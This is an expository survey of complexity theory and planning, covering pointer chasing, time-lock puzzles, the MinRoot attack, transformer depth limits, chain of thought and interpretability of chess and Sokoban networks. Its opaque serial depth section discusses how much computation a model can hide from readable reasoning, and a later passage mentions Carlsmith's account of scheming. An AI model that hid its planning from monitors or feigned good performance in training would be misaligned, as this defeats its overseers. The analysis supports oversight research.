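Nisan and Wigderson proved in 1993 that a method that is always right must then use at least c(n − k log n) bits, for some constant c. *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma* (Viola, 2025) gives a short proof of a lower bound of n/8 bits for every k, which is 131,072 bits in the example.

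Viola's proof removes the messages one at a time. Bob's first message rules out some of his possible lists and may make some of his pointers predictable. But if the whole conversation uses fewer than n/8 bits, at most a quarter of his pointers become predictable, and the trail has at least an even chance of entering his list at one that is still unpredictable. From there, the two face much the same problem with one fewer pointer and one fewer message. When no messages are left, one of them must give the first bit of a pointer that is still unpredictable, so no answer is always right.

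A missing message adds fewer bits if the players may occasionally be wrong. *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (Mao, Yang and Zhang, 2024) proves a lower bound of order n/k + k bits for random lists when the players have one message too few. This nearly matches the number of bits used by a method of Nisan and Wigderson's. When k is 10 and each list has a million pointers, the bound is on the order of 100,000 bits, compared with 200 when no message is missing. The difference shrinks on a longer trail, because the trail is more likely to pass through an entry that one player has already announced.

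A circuit that sees both lists can compose them in about log₂ k rounds, so the difficulty comes entirely from the limited communication between the two halves. Proofs about transformers use pointer chasing for this reason.

### Functions with public code

The theorem about random functions does not cover a function that a computer can run, because such a function has a program that can be read. An unconditional theorem that covers these functions is unlikely to be proved soon. If f is computable in polynomial time and T is polynomial in the input length, iterating f for T steps is a problem in P, so a proof that this takes more than polylogarithmic depth would prove P ≠ NC.

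Cryptography offers a practical test, because some of its systems need functions that stay sequential even for an attacker who has the code and many processors. One candidate is a chain of hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 scrambles any input into a fixed-length output, and in a chain each output becomes the next input. Mahmoody, Moran and Vadhan, in *Publicly Verifiable Proofs of Sequential Work* (2013), measure parallel time in rounds of queries and note that a random function is sequential by this measure. They consider it reasonable to conjecture that real hash functions are highly sequential too. But no real hash function has every property of a random one, and they point to schemes that are secure with a random function but insecure with any real hash function.

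Mahmoody and colleagues wanted to let someone prove that a certain amount of time had passed since they received a document. With a plain hash chain, the checker would have to either repeat every step or rely on complicated general-purpose proofs. Instead, their prover labels the nodes of a large network, computing each label by hashing the labels of the nodes that point to it. The prover then publishes a short commitment to all the labels, and the checker inspects a few random nodes and their neighbours.

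A prover could save time by inventing some labels, but the checker would probably notice if there were many. The network is designed so that removing any constant fraction of its nodes still leaves a path of length proportional to its size, so the honestly computed labels still contain a long chain. Researchers first studied such networks in the 1970s and 1980s, hoping to prove lower bounds for circuits. *Simple proofs of sequential work* (Cohen and Pietrzak, 2018) gives a simpler construction that doesn't use these networks.

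### Time-lock puzzles

*Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes an encryption scheme meant to keep a message unreadable for a chosen length of time. The sender multiplies two large secret primes to get n and uses the number a^(2^t) mod n to hide the key. A solver finds this number by starting with a and squaring t times, keeping only the remainder on division by n after each squaring.

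With the primes 11 and 23, n is 253. Starting from 2, ten squarings modulo n give 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. Exponents that differ by a multiple of (11 − 1)(23 − 1) = 220 give the same result, so the sender can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with 144. For a 2,048-bit n, this shortcut reduces the sender's work from a million squarings to about 2,000.

Finding the number that corresponds to 220 is as hard as factoring n. Rivest and colleagues knew of no obvious way to parallelize the squarings to any large degree, although some parallel work is possible within each one. In the 2019 talk *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest congratulated the first people to solve LCS35, a public puzzle from the 1990s.

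*Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers have proved that speeding up repeated squaring is as hard as factoring for generic algorithms, a restricted class that uses the arithmetic operations but not the way the numbers are written. Such an algorithm gets results without seeing how they are produced, like a planner that can only query its world model.

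### A parallel shortcut for roots

In 2018, Boneh, Bonneau, Bünz and Fisch defined verifiable delay functions. Such a function takes a prescribed time to compute, even on a parallel machine, but its output comes with a proof that anyone can check quickly. These functions can be used in blockchains that combine numbers from many participants into a lottery draw. The last participant could otherwise try many numbers and submit the one with the best outcome. A delay function prevents this if its result arrives only after the deadline for submissions.

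MinRoot was a candidate planned for the Ethereum blockchain. It updates two numbers, u and v, modulo a prime slightly above 2²⁵⁴. Round i replaces u with the fifth root of u + v, and v with the old u plus i. A typical run has about 2⁴⁰ (a trillion) rounds. The standard method finds each root with about 254 successive squarings. The designers claimed that nobody could run MinRoot more than twice as fast, even with 2¹²⁸ processors.

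Biryukov and colleagues found a parallel shortcut based on the fact that the root of a product is the product of the roots. A small example with cube roots modulo 101 shows how it works:

1. Prepare a table of cube roots of small primes: 26 for 2, 53 for 3 and 54 for 5.
2. To find the cube root of 29, multiply 29 by 2³. The result is 232, which is 30 modulo 101.
3. Factor 30 into 2 × 3 × 5. Its cube root is 26 × 53 × 54, which is 76 modulo 101.
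4. Divide by 2 to undo the second step. The answer is 38, and 38³ is indeed 29 modulo 101.

The standard method would compute 29⁶⁷, which takes six squarings in a row. If 2³ had not led to a product of small primes, 3³ or 4³ might have. For a large prime, the attack tries millions of multipliers in parallel and tests each result for divisibility by all the small primes at once.

With 2^54.5 processors, this method computes a root 42 times as fast as the standard one. A refined version achieves a speedup of 20 with only 2^29 processors (about 540 million) and a table of 2^40 entries. These estimates leave out communication time between processors, which could cancel the gain. A dedicated chip completes a round in 230 nanoseconds, during which light travels 70 metres, and the processors must share their results after every round. The attack nevertheless disproves the security claim, and the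 plans to use MinRoot are on hold.

The refined attack finishes the 254 squarings in each root in about the time of 13, even though they looked like dependent steps. The trillion rounds still have to follow one another, so the total time remains proportional to the number of rounds.

Adleman and Kompella had published a similar method in 1988, long before MinRoot. The *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot* explains that people had judged MinRoot by its resistance to attacks on hash functions and encryption, which test other properties. Few researchers had studied using a huge number of processors to speed up a basic calculation slightly, because it is wasteful. When few people have tried to parallelize a function, the lack of a known parallel shortcut is only weak evidence that the function is inherently sequential.

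### Repeated squaring in late 2026

Anyone who can factor n can use the sender's shortcut, so a fast factoring method would open every time-lock puzzle based on squaring. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) describes rumours in late November 2026 that an AI company had found such a method. The article also mentions that an Anthropic engineer factored a 270-digit number in September with the help of the company's model Claude, but this relied on coordinating computing capacity, not on a new algorithm. A 2,048-bit number is much longer, at 617 digits.

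On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. Two days earlier, bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) had relayed a Financial Times report, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the findings did not break RSA-2048, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring 2,048-bit numbers.

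A parallel shortcut for repeated squaring might also exist without progress on factoring. None of the titles in the *OpenAI Math Collection* of 7 October mentions such a shortcut. Repeated squaring therefore still appears to be inherently sequential as of 5 December 2026, but outsiders cannot tell whether the withheld results affect this.

### A model inside the planner

Some planners are limited to queries. For example, a chemist whose next experiment depends on the last result cannot finish in fewer rounds by hiring more laboratories, except by guessing results in advance. A planner with an internal world model also has the rule that produces the answers, so it may be able to rewrite many steps as one.

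Such a model cannot be both random and too large to list, because a random function on 50-bit states has no description much shorter than its full table. A planner with a model smaller than that table must be using a more compact rule, and the proof for random functions does not apply to such rules. Some compact rules have shortcuts, like the row of lamps whose steps combine into a 30 × 30 table, but others probably do not. For example, one step of a universal Turing machine is a very short rule, but predicting the machine's state after T steps is P-complete when T is polynomial in the input length.

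A planner with an internal model must therefore go step by step if the model's rule has no shortcut, or if the planner fails to find one that exists. MinRoot's designers knew the complete rule and still assumed that its roots had to be computed one squaring at a time.

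## What the theorems say about transformers of fixed depth

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, does a fixed number of rounds of computation for each piece of text it produces. If it plans with an internal world model before producing the next piece, the whole search has to fit into those rounds.

### How a transformer becomes a circuit

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer starts with attention, which combines information from different positions in the sequence. For each position, attention scores every position for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the information at those positions. A small network then processes each position's list separately.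 In a decoder, the kind of transformer that generates text, attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, and the final list at the last position determines the next token. Producing one token this way is called a pass.

In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) define a transformer's depth as its number of layers and its width as the product Hdp, where H is the number of attention heads per layer, d is the length of each list, and p is the precision in bits per number.

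Averaging is the only operation in a layer that involves all n positions at once, and it amounts to adding n numbers. Circuits with majority gates can do this in constant depth if each number has order log n bits. Every other operation in the layer involves only one or two positions at a time. A constant-depth circuit can therefore compute each layer, and also any fixed number of layers.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal used this kind of simulation in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) to prove that transformers with order log n bits of precision lie in TC0. They trace the limit to the way transformers process all positions in parallel. This parallelism makes it practical to train them at a massive scale, so any other architecture that scales as well will probably have similar limits. Liu and colleagues give state-space models such as Mamba as an example. The updates to these models'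 hidden state are linear, so a circuit can combine many of them into one, as with the row of lamps, instead of working through them one token at a time. An ordinary recurrent network has nonlinear updates and has to carry them out in order.

If TC0 differs from NC1, which nobody has proved, no transformer of fixed depth can solve an NC1-complete problem at every length in a single pass. Such a transformer then could not follow the counter on the ring of five squares through arbitrarily many moves, or find plans in arbitrarily large explicit problems. Proving these limits without the assumption would be as hard as proving that TC0 differs from NC1, because transformers whose width is polynomial in n can compute everything in TC0.

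Transformers of fixed depth that use a constant number of bits per number can solve only problems in AC0, so they cannot solve the lamp problem (parity) at every length. This limit does not depend on any unproven assumption. Whether a real network has constant or logarithmic precision is debatable. For an input of a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, so 16-bit numbers could count as either.

### Following a trail in log k layers

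Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a lookup task that seems to require sequential steps. For example, the string "baebcabebdea" ends in a. The previous a is followed by b, so the first hop leads to that b. The b before that one is followed by c, so the second hop leads to c. The task is to find the letter reached after k hops.

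"Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth" proves that a decoder with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers can follow k hops through a string, using a single head and vectors of constant length. Each hop goes from a letter to the position just after that letter's most recent earlier occurrence. Following 1,000 hops takes 11 layers. The first layer records at each position which letter comes before it, and the second uses this to find where one hop leads. Every position does this at the same time, so a third layer can look up the position one hop away and copy where its hop leads, which gives two hops. The next layer gives four.

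A matching lower bound depends on a conjecture about networks of computers that exchange messages in rounds, where each computer has too little memory for the whole input. According to the conjecture, these computers need order log N rounds to tell one ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points. They can simulate each layer of a narrow transformer in a constant number of rounds. If the conjecture is true, a transformer therefore needs order log k layers to follow k hops, provided that k is a fixed power of the input length N, at most √N, and that the number of heads times the list length is at most order k^(1−ε) for some fixed ε > 0.

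Trained networks behaved as the construction predicts. The researchers trained transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 letters, with up to 16 hops. Four-layer transformers could learn up to four hops, five-layer ones up to eight, and six-layer ones up to 16. Their attention patterns also closely matched the construction's intermediate results.

Recurrent networks do much worse on this task, because they read from left to right while the trail runs backwards. They need either k layers or a width of order N/k⁶, by an argument based on pointer chasing. This bound matters only for short trails in long strings. When N is a million, N/k⁶ is about 244 for four hops and 1 for ten hops.

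### Automata and maps

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, worked out how many layers are enough for two tasks closer to planning. Tracking a finite automaton through n symbols takes at most 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers. Deciding whether a path connects two states in a directed graph of n states, which is explicit planning with deterministic actions, takes at most 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers.

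The graph construction uses repeated squaring, with one layer for each round's AND gates and one for its OR gates. Each triple of states (start, halfway and end) has its own AND gate, so the input needs n³ blank padding tokens to hold the results. The other 18 layers work out which pair or triple each position represents and read off the answer. The clerk's safe problem has 32 states, so it would take 28 layers and 32,768 padding tokens.

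The table shows the largest problems these constructions can handle with a given number of layers.

| Layers | Hops along a trail | Symbols fed to an automaton | States in a planning problem | Padding tokens for planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 billion | 64 | 128 | 2 million |
| 48 | 10¹⁴ | 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 × 10¹³ |
| 80 | 6 × 10²³ | 262,144 | 2 billion | 10²⁸ |

For the planning problem, the number of padding tokens becomes unmanageable long before the number of layers does. Flattening an ordinary circuit involves the same tradeoff between depth and size.

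Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that extra width cannot replace the extra layers unless it grows faster than any polynomial, assuming the problems lie outside TC0. If P and NC differ, transformers of logarithmic or even polylogarithmic depth cannot solve P-complete problems, which include planning against an opponent and forward chaining.

### An unconditional bound for decoders

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) showed that one layer cannot reliably apply two functions in a row if the functions are defined on more values than the layer has parameters. In late 2024, *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, by Chen, Peng and Wu, extended this result to L layers and a chain of L functions, with a proof that relies on no unproved assumptions.

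In their task, the prompt lists L lookup tables, followed by a starting entry and a set of keys. The first table turns the starting entry into a new entry. Each later table needs both the latest entry and one of the keys. The prompt lists the tables in reverse order, so the last table to be used comes first. A decoder with L layers cannot do this if

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where n is the length of the prompt. With L + 1 layers, a width polylogarithmic in n is enough.

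The order of the prompt makes this hard. Positions in the first table can attend to the second table, which comes earlier, but not to the keys, which come later. They therefore cannot pick out which of the second table's many entries will matter, and a narrow network cannot pass them all on. Only the positions at the end of the prompt can attend to the keys, and they can do about one lookup per layer.

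Encoders, in which every position can read every other, need only on the order of log L layers for the same task. The theorem therefore reflects what a decoder can read at each position, not how deep a circuit for the task must be. Writing the prompt twice should also remove the difficulty, because the tables in the second copy come after the keys in the first.

The bound also does not apply at realistic sizes. A network with 32 heads, lists of 128 numbers and 16 bits per number has an Hdp of 65,536. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so the theorem would apply only to prompts of at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens. Each added layer divides the exponent by 16. The theorem also requires L to be at most about log log n, which is between four and five for a prompt of a million tokens.

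Much larger bounds exist for networks that compute with exact real numbers. Folding the interval from 0 to 1 in half k times produces a zigzag with 2^k straight pieces. A network with k small layers can compute this zigzag by folding once per layer, but a network with one hidden layer needs a unit for nearly every bend. Matus Telgarsky used rapidly oscillating functions to separate deep networks of this kind from networks of constant depth.

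Such theorems do not carry over to circuits that operate on bits. After 20 folds, the first binary digit of the result is 1 exactly when digits 20 and 21 of the input differ, which a circuit can check in one level. According to *Every Layer Counts* (2026), the corresponding separation for threshold circuits is unknown, and the natural-proofs barrier is an obstacle to proving it when the shallower circuit has four or more layers.

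A more general claim is that the depth needed to apply functions one after another grows in proportion to their number. If true, it would settle the question for planning, but in July 2026 *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* called it a plausible but open conjecture. If the claim holds for polynomially long chains of functions that are easy to compute, then P differs from NC, which nobody had proved by early December.

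### Chain of thought as added depth

In a single pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A transformer that generates a chain of thought also takes its own tokens as input, so a result from the last layer can feed back into the first. With 100 layers, a chain of 1,000 tokens allows up to 100,000 layers of dependent computation. But each return to the first layer carries only one token, which is about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens.

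*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) proves that a chain of T tokens lets a transformer of constant depth solve any problem that circuits of size T can solve. Constant precision and lists of order log n numbers are enough. One can picture the chain as the circuit's gate values written in order. For the four-gate circuit that became a planning problem, the chain would read 1, 0, 1, 1, and writing each value would mean looking up two earlier ones.

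How much a chain of thought adds to a transformer's power depends on its length. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal found that a logarithmic number of tokens adds little, and later work showed that such transformers remain in TC0. With a number of tokens proportional to the input length n, a transformer can solve any problem that takes linear time, but none that requires more than about n² steps. With polynomially many tokens, it can solve exactly the problems in P. The linear and polynomial results assume an idealized form of attention that divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions.

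The proof for P simulates a Turing machine. Each token records what the head wrote in one step, which way it moved and the machine's new state. The chain never shows the whole tape, so the transformer has to reconstruct the symbol under the head. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that the transformer adds up all the moves so far to find the head's position, looks for the most recent earlier step at that position, and reads what the machine wrote there.

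For problems that parallelize well, extra layers can replace many chain-of-thought tokens. A one-layer transformer needs at least k such tokens to follow k hops, unless its width is of order N/k⁶, whereas a transformer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers needs none. Nobody knows of a similar reduction for P-complete planning problems.

The extra depth comes from the content of the chain, not from the time spent writing it. If filler tokens replace the chain, the transformer can process all of them in one pass. *Ceiling of a Task* defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can achieve on it, and proves that a transformer whose chain has been erased or replaced by filler cannot exceed this ceiling, however it was trained. For combining a long list of even permutations of five objects, the ceiling is barely above the 1/60 accuracy of random guessing, provided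 that NC1 is not contained in TC0.

Small transformers trained to write out a chain of running results, one after each permutation, were right at every length tested. Their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters erased the chain. Open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters also lost 52 to 82 percentage points of accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems without their chains. Nobody knows how well a shallow network could do on those problems without a chain, so these losses show only that the models tested relied on their chains, not that every shallow network would have to.

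### Opaque serial depth

Safety researchers care how much a model can compute between the tokens that people can read, because a plan too long to fit there has to appear partly in the text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a measure of this called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a readable intermediate step. Length here means the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and has size polynomial in the number of parameters. Each gate in the circuit does one simple operation on numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication.

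Nobody can compute this minimum in practice, but writing down any circuit for the network gives an upper bound. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the bounds at the longest permitted input are 4,490 levels for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only about 2.6 times as high. Input length has little effect. The larger model's bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T for T tokens, so doubling the input adds 20 levels.

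The measure depends on which steps count as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that developers can apply before training. A step counts as readable if the model first learned to produce human text, code or images there, and if nobody has since added new kinds of output or made the text encode something else. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not disqualify a step, even if it makes the text hard to follow. The measure therefore tracks a model's architecture better than the readability of its reasoning.

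By this measure, the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years, roughly in line with their number of layers. Sheffield and colleagues also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, little of these models' progress since GPT-4 came from deeper forward passes.

Other designs could change this quickly. A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, which adds depth without adding parameters. *Loop as a Bridge* (2026) describes looping as a third way of scaling, alongside longer chains of thought and larger models. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that about log₂ n repetitions of one block are enough for both the automaton and the graph problem. In a recurrent network, the opaque depth can grow in proportion to input length. The same is true of models that feed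 their internal state, instead of a token, back into the first layer, if people cannot read that state. In such a model, the number of layers would not limit unwritten planning.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model starts with random noise and refines it into an answer over many rounds, sometimes thousands, each of which starts from the result of the one before. Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, these rounds add only a constant amount of depth, even though they run one after another. If each round uses a network in TC0, the whole model can then solve only problems in non-uniform TC0.

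The proof starts from a known bound on how fast these models converge. After T rounds, the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the correct one is at most

c · (d(log T)³/T + ε√(log T)),

where c is a constant, d is the dimension of the set of correct outputs, and ε is the network's average error in estimating how to remove noise. The length of the question does not appear in this formula. If d stays fixed and ε is small enough, some fixed number of rounds gives the right answer more than half the time, however long the question is. A fixed number of rounds in TC0 is still in TC0.

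Randomness is the remaining difficulty. The proof runs many copies of the model with different random numbers and takes a majority vote. With enough copies, for each input length, some choice of random numbers makes the vote correct on every input of that length. The proof gives no efficient way to find these numbers, so the result applies to non-uniform circuits.

For planning, the theorem covers a model that outputs whether a plan exists or what its first action is. It may not cover a model that produces a whole plan at once, because the output grows with the horizon and d may grow with it. It also does not apply to a badly trained network, or to one that uses the rounds for something other than removing noise. Such a network could in principle run any program, one step per round.

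Liu and colleagues point out that real diffusion models stop improving after fairly few rounds. Diffusion language models, for example, predict text about as well with 32 rounds as with 1,024. This fits the theorem, but it may only mean that typical text does not require long computations.

### One network and bounded inputs

A sceptic can object that theorems about TC0 do not apply to any actual network. TC0 describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, while a real transformer has perhaps a hundred layers and reads at most a fixed number of tokens. For inputs of bounded length, even a lookup table counts as a circuit of constant depth and size. Strictly speaking, then, the theorems do not rule out anything a particular network might do on inputs it can accept.

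The theorems are usually taken to describe how one network's performance changes as problems get longer. Liu and colleagues, for example, claim that a transformer with fixed parameters and a fixed number of passes cannot solve an inherently serial problem at every size. A network that can track 20 moves of a game but not 200 is consistent with this claim. In practice, it matters at what length the network begins to fail and how much an extra layer increases that length, and both have to be measured.

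Merrill and Sabharwal measured it by training transformers to combine even permutations of five objects. Networks with 6 to 24 layers, all with lists of 512 numbers, followed a line of the form

layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8,

where n is the longest sequence on which they were at least 95% accurate. Six layers reached about 23 permutations and 24 layers about 310, so doubling the length took roughly five more layers. When the depth stayed at six layers, doubling the length of the lists added only about seven permutations. If that trend continued far beyond the tested range, a six-layer network would need lists of about 2⁴⁹ numbers to match the one with 24 layers. *Ceiling of a Task* found the same pattern in smaller networks. Without a chain of thought, they did well only up to a certain length, which increased with the number of layers.

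These experiments support the reply for networks of up to 24 layers, but they also support part of the objection. The task is NC1-complete, so fixed-depth transformers probably cannot solve it at every length. Yet adding a few layers doubles the length they can handle, and by the known construction 80 layers are enough for 262,144 symbols. For explicit planning with deterministic actions, a hundred layers would be more than enough for any list of states that fits in the input, if the network had room for the padding. So a theorem that places a planning problem outside TC0 would not by itself show that a large network cannot solve the instances it is given.

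For P-complete planning, by contrast, no known method doubles the horizon with only a few more layers. The circuit for 1,000 states and an unpredictable opponent takes 110 levels at the start and 22 for each exchange. If the 11,662 levels of the largest Gemma 3 model could be wired freely, with as many gates as needed, the circuit could cover about 525 exchanges, and twice the depth would allow about twice as many. The real network cannot be rewired this way and would probably cover far fewer, but nobody has proved that a better circuit of this depth could not cover far more.

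## Whether a trained network has to compute the plan at run time

The theorems about transformers concern a network that must solve whatever instance of a planning problem appears in its input. They limit a network's behaviour in general only if the third premise holds, that the network must solve its problem afresh on each input. But training is a long serial computation, often with millions of updates that each start from the result of the last, and its results remain in the weights. If the world has not changed since training, a network may only have to look up what to do.

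### Four ways to skip the working

The simplest way to avoid computing a plan at run time is to store it. A clerk who opens the same safe every morning can remember the five actions in order. A plan of T steps takes a few bits of storage per step, and a circuit can pick any entry from a list of T with depth of order log T.

The chain of reasoning in Carlsmith's account of scheming ends in an even shorter conclusion, a single instruction to perform well in training. That instruction is the same on almost every input, so a network that had stored it would not need to derive it again, however long the chain was. A stored conclusion fails when circumstances change. If the porter moves the key, the clerk's list still gives the old hook, which is now empty, and does not include the reason the key mattered.

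A planner can also recognise its situation and look up the next move. Each entry in the table is one of five actions or "stop", which fits in 3 bits, so a table for all 32 of the clerk's situations takes 96 bits. Because the table covers every situation, a clerk who is interrupted halfway can still carry on. The depth needed to read the table depends on the number of situations, not on the length of the plan. This is true even for planning against an opponent, as long as the rules stay the same.

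The table needs a row for every situation, which comes to about 10¹⁵ rows with 50 facts. If the map of the building can change too, it needs a separate set of rows for each of up to 2^1,024 maps. The method fails in any situation without a row, unless the network has learned which unfamiliar situations resemble familiar ones.

A macro-action is a routine of several actions that the planner treats as one. Suppose the clerk knows 20 routines of ten actions each. A plan of 50 actions then takes five choices. The clerk stores 200 actions and can combine the routines into 3.2 million such plans, which would take 160 million stored actions if each plan were listed separately.

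Routines can contain other routines. The plan for the Towers of Hanoi with 50 discs can be written as three steps: move the top 49 discs aside, move the largest disc, and move the 49 back on top of it. Written out in full, the plan has about 10¹⁵ moves, but finding the first one means unpacking at most 50 levels of routines. Routines stop saving depth when the planner has to leave one halfway, for instance because a door is locked or another person responds. And if the routines have a fixed length, the number of choices still grows in proportion to T.

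The fourth way is to approximate by looking a few steps ahead and estimating how good the resulting situation is. If the estimates were exact, looking one step ahead would be enough for a plan of any length, because the clerk could always move to the situation with the fewest steps left. The estimator can be small if the world is regular, but in the worst case it is as large as a full table.

Small error rates matter more in long plans. If a planner chooses correctly 99% of the time and any error is fatal, it completes a plan of 50 choices about 60% of the time and a plan of 1,000 choices about 0.004% of the time. In many environments errors are less often fatal, because the planner can look again after each step and correct its course.

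### Telling serial computation, flattening and recall apart

A network can produce a correct answer by working through the steps in order, combining them in parallel, or recalling a result from training, and the answer alone does not show which method it used. Changes to the network and the task should affect each method differently. In the table, "reach" means the largest number of steps the network can handle.

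| Method | Reach as layers are added | Effect of filler tokens | New maps or facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial computation | Grows by a fixed number of steps per layer | None | Still works |
| Flattening | Can double with a few more layers | May help | Still works |
| Recall | Changes little | None | Fails |

Researchers can use filler tokens to tell the first two methods apart, because these tokens give a transformer more positions to compute at but no more layers. Researchers can also alter an intermediate result inside the network. If the answer changes to match, the network was using that result.

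None of these tests is conclusive alone. Real networks mix methods, and a network with enough layers to solve long problems may still fail on them because training never found a good solution.

### Chess without search

Chess has far too many positions to store in a table, so a network that plays well in a single pass must do something other than look up each position. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to rate every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion ratings and would have taken one processor about 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer with 16 layers and 270 million parameters to predict the ratings. To play, the network rates each legal move in a separate pass, and the program picks the move with the highest rating.

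On the website Lichess, the network reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people, but only 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33% of their starting positions appeared in its training data. The Stockfish ratings it was trained on would fill about 13 gigabytes at 7 bits each, while its parameters take about one gigabyte at 32 bits each. The network must therefore have compressed the results of Stockfish's earlier searches into rules that it uses to approximate Stockfish's ratings in new positions.

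The approximation sometimes fails in winning positions because the training data gave every position with a forced checkmate the same rating, 100%. The network therefore could not distinguish a win in three moves from a win in five, and it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing any of them.

Searching at run time still helps. The policy network of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, proposes moves in a single forward pass. It solved 88.6% of the puzzles alone and 99.6% with a search of 400 simulations. In a tournament, the search raised its rating from 2292 to 2858. With that gap, the version without search would score about 4% on average against the version with it.

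Ruoss and colleagues also varied the depth of smaller networks while keeping the parameter count fixed. Networks with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 54.7%, 40.5%, 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of 1,000 puzzles, respectively. Depth clearly matters up to about eight layers. If each layer let the network look one move further ahead, the 32-layer network should have beaten the 16-layer one. However, its layers were narrower, which may have cancelled the benefit.

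### Look-ahead inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether Leela's policy network considers future moves. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each square of the board as a token. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. Each puzzle has a best line of at least three moves, starting with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

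They ran the network on the original board and on a slightly altered one, then copied its internal values for a single square from the altered board's run into the original's. At layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move lands had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Doing it to the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

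One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this link had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A small classifier could predict the third move from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy.

These results are evidence that the network does not simply recall the first move, because its choice depends on information about a later move. The puzzles were selected to require look-ahead, so the results do not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

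Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves. The classifier's accuracy was low for the seventh move, which appears to be near the network's limit. In positions with two good lines, disturbing the squares of one often made the network choose the other.

The same head in layer 12 mattered for the third, fifth and seventh moves. Because a layer acts only once per pass, this suggests that the network handles several future moves partly in parallel. Cruz found no strong direct effect from the squares of the opponent's replies, although a classifier could read some information about them. The evidence shows that the network follows a few promising lines, but does not show that it checks every reply, as a guaranteed plan against an opponent would require.

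Leela's network may find the right line and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off, for each layer, the move the network would choose if it stopped there. They found 8,648 puzzles that an intermediate layer solved but the final output got wrong. The usual signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles.

The last layers had shifted the choice towards safer moves, but about 87% of the correct solutions involved a sacrifice, and 46% of the puzzles ended in checkmate. When the researchers pushed the network's internal values away from this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Look-ahead and learned habits compete within the same pass, so a wrong move does not prove that the network failed to compute the plan.

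### Sokoban and extra thinking time

The clearest evidence of serial planning comes from experiments with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The experiments use DRC, a recurrent network that runs the same layers several times before each move. It is trained by reinforcement learning and has no built-in search procedure.

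*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) found that many of this network's channels directly represent which way to move at a given square, either soon or later in the plan. Convolutions, which combine information from neighbouring squares, extend the planned paths, so longer paths need more rounds. Giving the network extra rounds by showing it the first position ten times before it moved increased the share of puzzles it solved by 4.7%.

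*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) explains that the extra rounds help by preventing greedy moves the network would otherwise make before its plan had settled. In ordinary play, the agent sometimes paces back and forth, which also gives the network extra time. The plans causally affect what the agent does.

A network can form a plan without recurrence. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found evidence of planning in DRC agents without extra internal rounds and in an agent with an ordinary feed-forward network. The feed-forward network has a fixed number of layers, so it must compute its plan within them or make a new plan after each move.

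The gain from extra rounds shows that this network plans serially, but not that Sokoban requires serial planning, since another network might find the same moves in fewer rounds.

### Planning a rhyme

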